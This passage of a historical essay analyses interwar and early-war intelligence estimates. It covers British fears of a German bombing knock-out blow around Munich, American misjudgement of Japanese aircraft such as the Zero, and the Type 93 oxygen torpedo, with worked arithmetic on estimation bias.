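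A German bombing offensive would also have been strongest on its first day. After the crisis, the Luftwaffe's chief of supply reported that front-line units had no reserves to replace accident losses or meet mobilisation needs. Supply and maintenance depots held only 4 or 5 per cent as many engines as were in service. Göring had refused advice to devote 20 to 30 per cent of production to spare parts. He put nearly all production into front-line aircraft because he wanted large numbers to impress Hitler and the world.

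Distance limited the German bombers more than serviceability did, and British staffs could have checked it on a map. In 1937, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the Air Ministry credited Germany with 800 bombers technically capable of attacking Britain from German soil. By September it had identified 738 in units and thought 500 to 600 of them serviceable, so it was already sensibly discounting the raw count. But the count of "technically capable" bombers didn't account for how many bombs each could carry that far. A bomber that needs more fuel to reach its target must usually carry fewer bombs, and German crews who kept out of Belgian and Dutch airspace would have had to fly a long way round.

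The German officers responsible for attacking Britain thought they could not do it effectively. In August 1938 a staff officer of Air Fleet 2, which covered the North Sea and the British Isles, said its attacks would amount to pinpricks. In late September its commander, General Hellmuth Felmy, told the high command that a war of destruction against England seemed out of the question with the means he had.

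Felmy's exercises in May 1939, eight months later, gave the same result. *Luftwaffe Air Intelligence During the Battle of Britain* reports that they showed the aircraft lacked range, the bombers were too few and the crews were poorly trained, particularly in instrument flying. Felmy told his subordinates that he would not have a single air division fully trained and ready to attack Britain that summer. A general staff appraisal drew on his conclusions and added that the air fleet could not cut off Britain's imports because it could not reach the western and southern ports. That May, Hitler told his commanders that the air force could blockade England at close quarters from western France, after Germany had occupied the Low Countries and defeated France. The premise about bases was therefore false in 1938 and 1939. It became true only through a land campaign that the knock-out blow was supposed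 to make unnecessary.

German bombers that reached England might still have missed their targets. In March 1939 Albert Kesselring, another air fleet commander, doubted that an average crew could hit its target with any accuracy at night or in bad weather. The Luftwaffe was developing radio beams to solve this problem and was about two years ahead of the RAF.

### Defences and morale

The Chiefs of Staff had better reason to be alarmed by the state of Britain's own defences. During the Munich crisis Fighter Command could mobilise twenty-nine squadrons, but only five had modern aircraft, Hurricanes whose guns did not yet work above 15,000 feet. Radar cover was partial and extended only from the Wash to Dungeness. London had 142 of its planned 450 barrage balloons, and about a third of the anti-aircraft guns and searchlights proposed in 1937 were available. Most bombers that reached England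 in September 1938 would have got through.

That premise weakened quickly because, as Byford explains, fast monoplane fighters and radar made interception practical. Controllers could send fighters towards a raid already detected instead of keeping patrols in the air. Fewer bombers would then reach their targets, and losses would leave fewer to return the next day.

Nobody had good evidence about how bombing would affect civilian morale, although the British forecasts of mass casualties and panic depended on it. German opinion was divided. According to one Luftwaffe report from the Spanish Civil War, repeated raids, even by small units, had deeply depressed the population of a city. Captain Heye of the German naval command came back from Spain in 1938 with the opposite impression, that bombing targets of little military importance seemed to strengthen resistance. The air staff made the same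 judgement about London in its appraisal of May 1939. Felmy himself was less sure, because he had heard about the panic in London during the Munich crisis and thought that a massive attack might break British resistance after all.

### From 4,800 tons to 1,800

Few papers show how Air Intelligence estimated the threat from the number of German bombers. The clearest surviving example is from June 1940, during the war, but Cox treats it as continuing the branch's pre-war habit of assuming the worst. Air Intelligence estimated that Germany had 2,500 bombers that could drop 4,800 tons of bombs a day. The estimate went into a paper by the Joint Intelligence Committee, where the three services and the Foreign Office pooled their assessments.

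Lindemann challenged the 4,800 tons at a meeting with Elmhirst on 5 July. Elmhirst explained that the figure assumed 80 per cent of the bombers flying with a full load, some of them making one or two sorties in the day. He then listed conditions that had not appeared in the committee's paper. The figure was for the first day, and would fall as aircraft broke down or were lost. Units would need rest beforehand to raise their serviceability, and reserve crews had to be ready. Bombers might keep up one or more sorties a day for the first week, but in falling numbers.

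By then British codebreakers were reading some of the Luftwaffe's Enigma-enciphered signals, which contained evidence of the state of its bomber units. Elmhirst used it to revise the estimate to 50 per cent availability and an average of one sortie a day, which gave 1,800 tons.

Cox does not report the bomb load or average sortie rate behind the first estimate, but both can be calculated if the revision kept the total of 2,500 bombers and the same load per aircraft.

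| | June 1940 | Revised, July 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers credited to Germany | 2,500 | 2,500 (assumed) |
| Share available | 80% | 50% |
| Bombers flying (arithmetic) | 2,000 | 1,250 |
| Tons per day | 4,800 | 1,800 |
| Tons per flying bomber per day (arithmetic) | 2.4 | 1.44 |
| Sorties per flying bomber per day | 1.67 (arithmetic) | 1 |
| Load per sortie, in tons (arithmetic) | 1.44 | 1.44 |

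The revised figure of 1,800 tons from 1,250 sorties implies a load of 1.44 tons per sortie. The June figure needed 2.4 tons from every bomber that flew. At that load, each bomber had to make an average of 1.67 sorties, with two-thirds flying twice and a third flying once. If Elmhirst had also cut the number of bombers, say to 2,000, the load would be 1.8 tons and the June sortie rate would be 1.33.

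On the first reading, the estimate fell by 62.5 per cent although the number of bombers in the German order of battle stayed the same. Lower availability and a lower sortie rate each account for about half of the fall. Lindemann also disputed the number of aircraft, but the tonnage was wrong largely for other reasons.

The 80 per cent figure had some basis, because Germany had 92 per cent of its bombers serviceable in September 1938, after the kind of pause that Elmhirst's second condition required. But that condition did not hold when the estimate circulated. In *Imminence of a German Invasion of Great Britain* (1940), dated the day before the meeting with Lindemann, the Joint Intelligence Committee told the War Cabinet that most German air units would not finish refitting before 15 July.

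That paper also shows how the committee could have presented the tonnage estimate. Its appendix listed seventeen pieces of evidence and graded most of them, with a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the likelihood of the report. The committee still overestimated the threat. It expected large raids at any moment and thought a full invasion possible from mid-July, although Hitler had ordered his forces to start planning one only on 2 July. But a minister who doubted the conclusion could see how much of the evidence came from a single class of source. Ministers could not check the figure of 4,800 tons in the same way, because it did not show the assumptions about the rest period, reserve crews and second sortie behind it.

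### When a high figure is prudent

How far above the best estimate a planner should go depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose that underestimating the enemy by one bomber costs four times as much as overestimating by one. An officer has a planning figure and wonders whether to raise it by one aircraft. Let *p* be the probability, in his judgement, that the true number is no higher than his present figure. If it is no higher, the extra aircraft wastes one unit of cost. If it is higher, the extra aircraft saves four. He should therefore go on raising the figure as long as

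4 × (1 − *p*) > *p*

and stop when *p* reaches 0.8. He should plan on the 80th percentile of his beliefs, the number that he thinks has four chances in five of being high enough. In general the right percentile is the cost of underestimating divided by the sum of the two costs, here 4 ÷ (4 + 1).

In the earlier example, an analyst thinks a neighbour has between 400 and 900 bombers, most probably 600. If the probability he assigns to each number rises steadily from 400 to a peak at 600 and then falls steadily to 900, his 80th percentile is about 727. That is a prudent number for planning air-raid shelters. It is 127 above his best estimate and 173 below his worst case, so planning on 900 is not justified even if underestimating is four times as bad as overestimating.

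A second planner who takes 727 for a best estimate and wants the same margin of safety will add another 127 and plan on 854. His reasoning is sound, but he has counted the margin twice because nobody told him that 727 already included it.

Multiplication has a similar effect within a single estimate. An analyst might set each of the four numbers behind a daily tonnage at its 80th percentile and think he was being moderately careful at every step. If the numbers are independent and about equally uncertain in percentage terms, their product is at roughly the 95th percentile of his beliefs about the total (assuming bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale). That would be the right figure only if underestimating were about twenty times as harmful as overestimating.

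Elmhirst's figure of 4,800 tons was a reasonable basis for deciding how many fire engines London might need on one very bad day, but not for judging how long Britain could hold out, which depended on the average weight of attack over weeks. Officers who knew how Air Intelligence worked lowered its estimates in their own minds, but readers further away had no warning that they should. Slessor, by then director of plans, welcomed the revision and said he had always felt that the staff was "loading the scales unduly against ourselves". Sholto Douglas, the deputy chief of the air staff, said he had thought the old figure too high when he first saw it.

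How much worse it is to estimate too low than too high also depends on the decision, and one figure may have to inform several. Too low an estimate is the dangerous error for a minister ordering fighters. But when a minister is deciding whether to support an ally, too high an estimate may be as dangerous, because it can persuade him to abandon the ally needlessly.

### Munich

Ministers faced the second kind of decision in September 1938. Neville Chamberlain, the Prime Minister, came back from meeting Hitler at Godesberg and told the Cabinet that as he flew up the Thames he had imagined German bombers taking the same course. The Chiefs of Staff had told ministers in March that an air offensive would do more damage in 1938 than in 1939, because Britain had fewer defences. They were right about the damage each bomb-load might do, but they assumed that Germany was ready to bomb Britain.

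Historians disagree about whether such estimates drove appeasement, the policy of settling German demands by concession, or whether ministers used them to support a policy they had already chosen. Chamberlain's remark and the repeated warnings of the Chiefs of Staff support the first view. Murray doubts it, arguing that by September many leading appeasers believed the West could beat Germany. Late that month the British military also expressed confidence in the ultimate outcome, yet the policy did not harden. Lord Halifax, the Foreign Secretary, told the Cabinet that he could not feel justified in an action that would cause "such untold suffering". Murray attributes this reluctance mainly to memories of the First World War.

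Dread of war and fear of bombing cannot be fully separated, because people who dreaded another war in 1938 expected it to include bombing. But if fear of a knock-out blow had been decisive, confidence in eventual victory should have weakened the case for concession more than it did.

Byford's account of defence policy partly supports the second view. In 1934 Chamberlain, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, rewrote the official rearmament proposals to favour the RAF at the army's expense. He wanted to protect the economy and thought voters would not accept another army on the continent. The belief that the next war would be won or lost in the air suited that policy. By 1938 the policy had made the air threat seem larger, because Britain had almost no army to send to France and could do little to influence a land campaign. This is policy fit in a broad sense, but it does not show that Air Intelligence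 shaded its numbers to please Chamberlain. The fear already existed in 1923, and the Air Staff had opposed hasty expansion.

On this evidence, the air estimates made the Munich Agreement easier to defend but were probably not necessary for it. Ministers had other reasons to avoid war, and some of those reasons would have applied even if Britain had estimated the German bombing threat correctly.

A related dispute is whether the year gained at Munich helped Britain more than Germany. In *Britain's 1939 Defences*, a 1953 newspaper report, Air Marshal Sir Robert Saundby, a wartime deputy head of Bomber Command, defended Chamberlain for gaining time. He rejected the argument that German strength had grown faster than British strength over that year. *The Eve of the War* supports him on the air defences. By the spring of 1939 Britain could deploy 570 heavy anti-aircraft guns and nearly 2,000 searchlights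 within two days, and by the summer it had 200 modern fighters in reserve, compared with none a year earlier.

Despite those gains, France and Britain had lost the support of some thirty Czech divisions, and Murray thinks the Luftwaffe was in a considerably better position in September 1939 than a year before. The weakness of British air defences in 1938 does not prove that Britain needed the year to escape a knock-out blow, because Felmy could not have delivered one. The defences became indispensable in 1940, after Germany had won the bases that he lacked. Whether Germany could have won those bases after a war with Czechoslovakia in 1938 would have depended on the armies.

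### Fighters and the Battle of Britain

Overestimating the bomber threat had the useful effect of strengthening the case for fighters. Sir Thomas Inskip, the Minister for the Co-ordination of Defence, reviewed air strategy and concluded that the RAF's most important function was now air defence. Byford thinks politics influenced him as much as strategy did, because fighters were cheaper and quicker to build than bombers and the government was under pressure to match German numbers. After Munich the Air Ministry announced that fighters would have priority. Its next expansion plan, Scheme M, raised the number of home fighter squadrons from thirty-eight to fifty, but also raised the number of bomber squadrons from seventy-three to eighty-five, so the ratio of fighters to bombers changed only from about 1:2 to 1:1.7. It mattered more that factories now delivered fighters first, and output of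 Hurricanes and Spitfires in early 1939 was about a quarter above forecast.

Sir Hugh Dowding, who led Fighter Command, fought the Battle of Britain in 1940 with intelligence that still exaggerated German strength. Cox finds that this did not harm his conduct of the battle. Dowding was already convinced that he had to conserve his squadrons, and an inflated estimate would presumably have reinforced that view. In early September, Enigma decrypts showed about 160 heavy bombers moving from Scandinavia to Belgium and France. Keith Park, who commanded the fighters in south-east England, asked for two to six more squadrons. Dowding gave him two day-fighter squadrons, at airfields that had suffered only sporadic attacks, and took away one night-fighter squadron.

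Air Intelligence also misread German strategy in August because it had overestimated the force. It believed the Luftwaffe was holding back many of its long-range bombers until it had won air superiority, but the Germans had committed nearly everything by mid-month. The mistake again encouraged Dowding to conserve his fighters, which was the right policy for other reasons. An underestimate might have tempted him to use them up. Cox adds that under a less determined government after the fall of France, the exaggeration might have had serious political consequences. His finding therefore applies to one commander whose strategy happened to suit the error, and does not show that overestimation is safe in general.

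The exaggerated reserves probably also helped to hide how far British claims exceeded German losses. Between 8 August and 2 October British fighters and anti-aircraft guns claimed 2,091 German aircraft. Air Intelligence could identify only 837 of these from wreckage and intercepted signals, and the actual loss was about 1,300. On Cox's total of about 3,000 German aircraft, including reserves, the claims amounted to 70 per cent of the force before replacements. The continuing raids should therefore have raised suspicion, but the claims were easier to believe when the reserves were thought to be much larger. In October Air Intelligence noticed the gap between claims and identified losses but blamed its sources instead of questioning the claims. Fighter Command still accepted such claims during its 1941 offensive over the continent, and believed it was winning a battle of attrition while it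 suffered severe losses.

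## Japanese aircraft and the belief that Japan could only copy

American intelligence officers underestimated Japan's aircraft, whereas British Air Intelligence overestimated what German bombers could do. Most Americans who reported on Japan thought its engineers could build aircraft but not design them, which had once been true. Pyke finds that American knowledge of Japanese air power was good at every level in the 1920s. It declined from 1930, as Japan restricted access, and after 1937 it rested largely on newspapers, official statements and old beliefs.

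### When copying was the right description

In 1919 the Japanese navy had 32 aircraft, all of them foreign. To catch up, it turned to Britain, which sent a group of instructors known as the Sempill Mission. The British agreed to give extensive help because they assumed the Japanese could copy foreign equipment but not improve on it. A 1924 American report described how Japan bought the best foreign aircraft it could find, then copied both the aircraft and the methods of making them. In May 1925 the American naval attaché concluded that Japan had yet to produce an aircraft or engine of its own "of any value whatsoever".

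Copying made Japan easy to assess. If a Japanese factory was building a French design under licence, an analyst could check how the French original performed. Western engineers who had helped the Japanese also shared what they knew when they came home. Dr Rohrbach, a prominent designer of metal aircraft, gave the Office of Naval Intelligence technical details of the aircraft and engines that Japan wanted to build under licence. Copies also tended to be outdated, because countries rarely export their best military equipment. A general summary of June 1927 judged Japan three years behind the leading powers in engines and airframes, and unable to compete with them for another 20 years if current trends continued.

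Japan's aircraft industry was already changing. The same summary reported that about half of Japan's aircraft now came from Japanese factories, that an observer could not tell them from French-built ones, and that Japan was importing "brains instead of equipment". It ended with a scenario in which Japan's air services had improved enough to defend the home islands. A year later Major W. B. Duty, who had toured many air stations and factories, found that Japanese engine designers were studying how to improve foreign designs, though not how to create original ones. These reports gave later readers good reason to keep checking Japan's progress, because a country that copies well and has started to modify what it copies may soon design for itself.

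### Shrinking access

The American naval attaché's visits to Tateyama, a naval air station that opened in 1930, show how access shrank. In December 1930 the Japanese escort talked openly and the visitors went into the machine shop. In January 1932 they still entered many buildings, but their escort would only make small talk. In 1933 they saw inside one hangar, and someone who read their report underlined the words "one hangar". Access improved in 1935, when an American asked why the station had enlarged its hangars and was told that it expected much larger bombers of a new type. In 1936 the two escorts had been at Tateyama for less than a month, spoke no English and claimed to know almost nothing about aviation. They proposed a 20-minute tour, which the Americans stretched to four hours, but the visitors spent only about an hour inspecting anything.

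Japan also restricted visiting engineers and pilots. In 1935 Philip Lucas, a test pilot for the British firm Hawker, waited a week at an air base before his hosts let him into the main Nakajima aircraft factory. He suspected they were using the time to hide sensitive equipment and people. Victor Bertrandias, of the American firm Douglas, had to pilot a flying boat from Kobe to Fukuoka without maps, on courses that kept him away from the Kure shipyards. When his escorts told him to head for a cloud-covered mountain range, he refused and decided to land in the Straits of Shimonoseki, a forbidden zone. After that, the Japanese showed him nothing important.

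Meanwhile Japan was changing how it obtained its aircraft. The naval treaties limited its warships, so the navy put more effort into air power. Under what officials called the prototypes system, the army and navy specified the performance they wanted and firms competed to meet it. The losing firm then built the winner's design under licence and so learned its rival's techniques. By the middle of the decade this system had produced the G3M, a twin-engined navy bomber, and the A5M, a carrier fighter. Pyke considers the G3M the finest bomber then in service anywhere and the A5M the best carrier fighter.

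The foreign analyst D. Streshnevsky noticed the change early. In a book published in Moscow's military press in 1934, he wrote that Japan had stopped importing aircraft in bulk in 1931 and engines in late 1932, and was re-equipping its units with its own designs. He exaggerated how far this had gone, since the navy's new dive-bomber that year was a German Heinkel modified to fly from carriers, but he was right that Japan was moving toward its own designs. Pyke points out that the Soviet Union feared Japan more than Britain or America did, and was in a similar position. The American attaché's office translated the book in 1936.

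Its other informants disagreed with him. In 1935 a Mr Parker of the British firm Bristol called the Japanese "notorious copyists", and said the heads of Japanese firms did not trust their junior designers and preferred to copy designs that worked. Pyke treats Parker's view as typical of Western opinion. Parker's explanation had probably been true a few years earlier.

### Evidence that changed nothing

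The war in China closed Japanese factories and airfields to the attachés, but it also let the Chinese examine downed Japanese aircraft. After an A5M came down over Nanchang in February 1938, a Chinese commission tested it extensively. The resulting American report found that Japanese firms had made the airframe, engine, propeller shafts and instruments. Some parts were built under foreign licence, but Japanese engineers had designed many of the others. The report concluded that Japan could now build aircraft without foreign supplies. According to Pyke, no other report drew this general conclusion from the characteristics of a particular aircraft.

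When the G3M appeared over China in 1937, American observers immediately concluded that it was a copy of the German Junkers Ju 86, although the G3M was better in every way. In July 1939 the naval attaché and both his assistants spent an hour inspecting one at Haneda airport. They thought it modern and well built, but called it a copy of a Heinkel with ailerons taken from Junkers. They also failed to see that it could carry torpedoes. The Americans had now attributed the design to two different German firms, which should have made them consider that it might be Japanese.

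The Americans had even better data on the B5N, the Japanese navy's carrier attack aircraft. In July 1939 the assistant naval attaché for air photographed three of them over Yokohama and estimated their performance accurately, except that he put the speed too low. That November he inspected one for an hour from 50 feet away. In 1940 the military attaché in Chungking, China's wartime capital, forwarded accurate test results for an improved version that the Chinese had captured intact. In Pyke's judgement the B5N was by far the best aircraft of its kind until mid-1942, but none of the reports mentioned that it was an entirely Japanese design.

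Some reports even named foreign originals for aircraft that did not exist. In August 1940 the naval attaché described a new army dive-bomber, the Type 99, with a retractable undercarriage, and called it a copy of a French Dewoitine with German dive brakes. The army and navy each had a Type 99 dive-bomber, because type numbers came from the year in the Japanese calendar. The report probably mixed up the two and added features that neither had. In November a "reliable" source said the new Zero fighter had two engines, one pulling and one pushing, and the attaché decided that it was based on the Fokker D.23.

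Designers in different countries were solving similar problems with similar materials, so modern bombers all looked somewhat alike. An observer who assumed that a Japanese aircraft must be a copy could always find a possible original, so nothing he saw would count against his belief.

An analyst willing to change his mind would not have needed much evidence. Suppose that in 1937 he put the odds at 19 to 1 that Japan still depended on foreign designs. Suppose also that he was three times as likely to see a good aircraft with no known foreign original if Japan was designing its own. Each independent case would then divide the odds by three:

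19 : 1 → 19 : 3 → 19 : 9 → 19 : 27

After three cases he should have thought it more likely than not that Japan was designing its own aircraft, and after five he should have been about 93 per cent sure. These figures are illustrative, but the A5M, G3M and B5N could have been the three cases. If he thought each sighting was equally likely whether or not Japan copied, the odds would have stayed at 19 to 1 against Japan designing its own aircraft, however many he saw.

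Repetition strengthened the belief. By the late 1930s the attachés depended on newspapers, aviation magazines and books, many of which repeated judgements from the 1920s. A magazine and an attaché's report might therefore agree simply because both relied on the same old observations. Even William Puleston, who directed naval intelligence from 1934 to 1937, claimed without evidence in a 1941 book that American aircraft were faster, more manoeuvrable and better designed than Japanese aircraft, partly because the Japanese lacked inventiveness.

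Reporters also failed to distinguish between kinds of dependence. Japan still imported most of its machine tools and built some foreign engines under licence, but that did not mean it needed foreigners to design its aircraft. A July 1937 report called Japan's expansion programme "relatively sound" and described its production as gradually catching up with America's, but predicted that the programme would fail unless Japan acquired foreign personnel, material and ideas wholesale.

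The Diplomat, in a commentary on Pyke's work, argues that existing biases can fill gaps in information, and warns that American analysts could misjudge China's aircraft industry in the same way. Missing information explains much of the vagueness in the reports on Japan, but not the B5N case, in which the Americans had a photograph, a close inspection and test results.

### The Zero

In October 1937 the Japanese navy set out its requirements for a carrier fighter to succeed the A5M, with twice the range of any fighter then in service. The result was the A6M, known as the Zero because its official name was Type 0, after the Japanese year 2600. According to Bergin's *Claire Lee Chennault and the Problem of Intelligence in China*, the first Zeros had appeared over Chungking by the autumn of 1940 and eliminated what remained of the Chinese air force.

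Claire Chennault, a retired American army airman who had advised the Chinese since 1937, had already tried to report on Japanese fighters. In 1939 the Chinese captured an intact Type 97, an army fighter that the Allies later called "Nate". Chennault had pilots test it against British, American and Russian aircraft, and he gave US military intelligence a thick dossier on it. The War Department replied that aeronautical experts thought it impossible to build an aircraft with such performance to the specifications he submitted. In late 1940 he brought data on the Zero to Washington, but by his account nobody circulated it.

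Bergin draws heavily on Chennault's memoirs, and Chennault was hardly a neutral witness, because his army career had stalled partly over his views on fighters. But the American assistant naval attaché also met with disbelief. In January 1941 the Japanese let him sit in a Zero's cockpit at an exhibition at Haneda. He reported the plane's weight, engine power, undercarriage design and the alloy in its wings and fuselage. Some readers accused him of putting the weight too low and the speed too high. American engineers could not understand why anyone would build such a light fighter, because they would not have done so themselves.

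This was mirror-imaging, and the Americans could have corrected it using what they knew about Japanese industry. Japan had difficulty making powerful engines. A designer with a weak engine can either accept poor performance or save weight, and Jiro Horikoshi, who designed the Zero, saved weight. He left out pilot armour and self-sealing fuel tanks. Japan's weak engine industry was therefore a reason to expect either a poor fighter or a light one.

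American analysts also misunderstood a prisoner's account of the Zero. A captured Japanese bomber pilot told the Chinese that the fighter was meant to dive on an enemy, zoom upwards and dive again, without long aerobatic combat. He was describing a tactic that uses height and speed to give an opponent little chance to fire back, and American fighter pilots learned similar methods. The analysts took him to mean that the Zero could not manoeuvre well. In July 1941 Major Ronald Boone, relying on Chinese reports and physical descriptions of the aircraft, wrote that it lacked extensive aerobatic ability and had a large turning circle.

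Better evidence had just become available. On 20 May 1941 the Chinese shot down a Zero at Chengdu. They measured the wreckage, questioned prisoners and produced drawings and a data sheet. Warbird Forum's *Sussing out the 'Chengdu Zero'* reproduces the sheet from Chennault's papers and describes who received the material. Major James McHugh, the American naval attaché in Chungking, sent the drawings to the Navy Department and gave a copy to Chennault, who returned to China in August. Chennault passed the material to the War Department, which ignored it. He also used it to train the American Volunteer Group, the airmen he was preparing in Burma to fight for China.

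The sheet's figures contradict Boone, though he may not have seen it. An aircraft uses the lift of its wings to turn, so, other things being equal, the radius of its tightest turn is proportional to its wing loading, its weight divided by its wing area. The sheet gives a normal loaded weight of 5,136 pounds and a wing area of 256 square feet, or about 20 pounds per square foot. Pyke describes the Zero's wing loading as exceptionally low. The reproduced sheet prints the wing loading as 6.12, apparently because someone entered the weight per horsepower instead, so a reader would have had to do the division himself.

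The speed on the sheet was close to the truth. It gives 305 mph at the engine's rated power and 314 mph at a higher supercharger pressure. Americans later repaired a Zero that had crashed in the Aleutian Islands in June 1942, and measured 326 mph at 16,000 feet. The higher Chinese figure was therefore less than 4 per cent too low. Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum's *How fast was the Zero?* (2012) compares the aircraft with Allied fighters of the period:

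| Fighter | Top speed | Height |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (A6M2 Model 21) | 317–332 mph | 16,000 ft |
| P-40B/C (US) | 340 mph | not stated |
| P-40E (US) | 355 mph | 15,000 ft |
| F4F-3 Wildcat (US) | 331 mph | 21,000 ft |
| F4F-4 Wildcat (US) | 319 mph | 25,000 ft |
| Hurricane II (British) | 330 mph | 15,000 ft |
| Spitfire V (British) | 375 mph | 20,000 ft |

Small differences in the table mean little because the tests used different altitudes and probably different loads. Warbird Forum also notes that only two of the publications it compared on the Zero's performance gave a source for their data. Still, the Zero was clearly slower than the P-40 and about as fast as the Wildcat and Hurricane.

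The Zero's advantages were its range and climb. The Chinese sheet gives a range of 698 miles without an external fuel tank and 1,207 miles with one. The Japanese navy had asked for double the range of contemporary Allied fighters, and Pyke says it got it. The sheet gives a climb rate of 3,022 feet a minute at sea level and 4.3 minutes to reach 13,120 feet. According to Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum, tests showed the Zero climbed better than American fighters. Its sustained rate was not remarkably higher, but it was far better in a zoom, the short, steep climb a pilot gets by pulling back on the stick.

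The Zero turned superbly at moderate speeds. Its large ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll an aircraft into a turn, grew heavier above about 180 mph, and above 300 mph it rolled badly. The P-40 could also dive much faster. Boone was therefore wrong about the Zero at the speeds where pilots fight by turning, but it did manoeuvre poorly at high speed.

By autumn 1942, the intelligence summaries collected in *US intelligence data on IJN Type 0 carrier fighter* warned American pilots never to dogfight a Zero. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Captured Zero Fighters Yielded Intelligence for Allies*, instructors told pilots who needed to escape to dive at high speed and roll right, because the Zero had trouble following them.

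Chennault's men had some of this information before they fought, but the drawings were inaccurate. The Chengdu Zero had lost its tail, so the Chinese drew it with a tail like an army fighter's. The drawing looked very like the Ki-43, a different army fighter, and Warbird Forum suggests this helped convince the American volunteers that they were fighting Zeros in Burma.

### What the Americans got right

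American observers were right about the industry behind these aircraft. In 1930 Kawasaki's aircraft and engine factory in Kobe had about 200 machine tools for cutting and shaping metal parts, almost all of them American. The naval attaché reported in 1925 that Japanese factories took much longer than American ones to switch to a new type of aircraft.

Lieutenant Colonel William Crane, the military attaché, explained in 1936 that in wartime, factories already short of skilled workers would have to expand using the same limited pool of labour, and an enemy could easily cut off their raw materials. Pilot reserves barely met peacetime needs, so losses would force Japan to shorten training. Crane still expected the Japanese air services to be a challenge in the short term. In a report the Americans received in February 1937, a British officer attached to a Japanese air regiment added that units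 flew their "reserve" aircraft as much as the others and sometimes had no reserve at all.

An American handbook on the Japanese air services from September 1940 contained both right and wrong judgements. It claimed that Japan's efficient aircraft derived entirely from Western models. It also estimated how fast Japan could build aircraft in an emergency, and warned that it could keep up that rate for only a few months because of shortages of machine tools, raw materials and skilled labour.

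The war confirmed the judgements about industry. The J2M, a Japanese navy interceptor, first flew in March 1942, nearly three months before the American Hellcat. But the first production Hellcat was finished in the same month that the Japanese navy accepted the J2M for production. Six months later, the Japanese navy had received only 14 J2Ms. Between 1942 and 1945 American factories built 23,505 Hellcats and Corsairs, another new naval fighter. That was 2.4 times the 9,793 comparable newer fighters that Japan built for both its air services.

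Japan also struggled to reproduce foreign technology. The Japanese army's Ki-61 fighter used a modified German engine, built under licence. The engine was highly reliable in German service but often failed in the Ki-61, because Japanese factories lacked the precision tools and skilled workers to build it well. In this case Japan found it easier to design a good fighter than to copy its engine, which is nearly the reverse of what the Americans had believed.

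### Right about the long war

Pyke argues that because the Americans were planning for a long war, their correct judgements mattered more than their errors. He thinks errors about Japanese tactics and technology contributed much less to the early defeats than surprise and Japan's greater local strength. Pearl Harbor supports his view, because the battleships had only a quarter of their heavy anti-aircraft guns manned on the morning of 7 December 1941, and accurate data on the Zero would not have changed that.

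His argument is weaker for the Philippines and Singapore, where ignorance of Japanese equipment was one cause of the surprise. He acknowledges that the long range of Japanese aircraft caught the defenders there unprepared. The Chinese data sheet gave the Zero a range of 1,207 miles, which implied that it could escort bombers to a target almost 600 miles away, less an allowance for combat and reserve fuel. Commanders who knew this would have had reason to prepare for attacks on airfields farther from Japanese bases. They might still have lost those airfields, since Japan had the stronger forces.

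Errors about an aircraft's performance are also easier to correct once a war begins. Frederick Trapnell, who worked on the captured Zero, said the tests gave the same general impression as interviews with pilots who had fought it. A serious error about Japanese industry, by contrast, could have misdirected American production for years. But pilots die when an error has to be corrected in combat. Pyke cites a case in the Philippines in which fighter pilots did not know how to fight the Zero because others had not believed the details and had not passed them on.

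The accurate judgements may have made the errors easier to miss. Pyke cites the historian Douglas Ford, who thinks Americans dismissed the Japanese navy's capabilities partly because they knew Japan was strategically and industrially weak. Officers who expected Japan to lose a long war had less reason to study how well it might fight at the start.

The estimate was a success for the staffs planning that long war but a failure for the pilots and base commanders who faced the first attacks. The Americans could have reduced that failure with information they already had.

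## Japanese torpedoes and the use of one's own engineering as a guide

American engineers doubted reports of the Zero's weight because they would never have built so light a fighter. The US Navy judged Japanese torpedoes the same way. In 1940 it rejected a report that Japan had a ship-launched torpedo driven by oxygen, which Japanese cruisers had carried since 1938. In early 1941 it also assumed that Pearl Harbor was too shallow for torpedoes dropped from aircraft. Japan finished adapting its aerial torpedo for shallow water only weeks before using it, however, so there was much less to discover than with the oxygen torpedo.

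### How the Type 93 worked

An ordinary torpedo of the period burned fuel in compressed air, sprayed water into the hot gas and drove its engine with the mixture of gas and steam. Most of the air was nitrogen, which does not burn. The nitrogen added weight, took up space and left the engine as bubbles that made a visible track on the surface. Torpedo designers in several navies saw that pure oxygen would solve both problems, as Milford explains in *Imperial Japanese Navy Torpedoes Part II*. The exhaust of an oxygen torpedo dissolves readily in water, so it leaves almost no track.

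The Type 93 carried 299 kg of oxygen. Milford equates this to 1,495 kg of air, but air is about 23 per cent oxygen by weight, so the true figure is nearer 1,300 kg. Either way, the Japanese saved roughly a tonne of weight in a torpedo of about 2.7 tonnes, and they used the saving for more range and explosive.

The American counterpart was the Mark 15, the standard torpedo of US destroyers. The Mark 15 figures below come from *Torpedoes*, a chapter in the official history of the Bureau of Ordnance, the US Navy's weapons department. The Type 93 figures come from *The Tides of History* (2019), a naval history blog.

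| | Type 93 | Mark 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 24 in | 21 in |
| Explosive charge | 1,078 lb | about 500 lb (1937) |
| Range at high speed | 21,900 yd at 48–50 knots | 6,000 yd at 46 knots |
| Range at medium speed | 35,000 yd at 40–42 knots | 10,000 yd at 34 knots |
| Range at low speed | 43,700 yd at 36–38 knots | 15,000 yd at 28 knots |

The Type 93 at its fastest setting ran more than three and a half times as far as the Mark 15. The American charge later grew to 825 lb, according to The Tides of History.

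Other navies had given up on pure oxygen because it reacts violently with oil and grease, which are everywhere in a ship and inside a torpedo. Japan had also abandoned its first experiments in 1918 after repeated explosions, according to NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site. It resumed them because of an intelligence report that was only half right. In 1928, Japanese officers at the Whitehead torpedo works in Weymouth told Tokyo that the British battleships *Nelson* and *Rodney* carried torpedoes driven by oxygen or oxygen-enriched air. The torpedoes actually used enriched air. By the end of that year, the naval arsenal at Kure was working on oxygen again.

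The most dangerous moment was starting the engine, so the Japanese started it on ordinary air and then switched to oxygen. They also machined and cleaned the oxygen pipes to remove oil and the small pits where it could collect. They test-fired a pure oxygen torpedo in 1933 and adopted it in 1935.

### The report from Tokyo

Japan guarded the weapon closely. Crews recovered every practice torpedo, sometimes after hours of searching, and most of a ship's crew did not know what the "secondary air tank" held. Even so, the American naval attaché in Tokyo, Commander Henri Smith-Hutton, learned of the torpedo in 1940.

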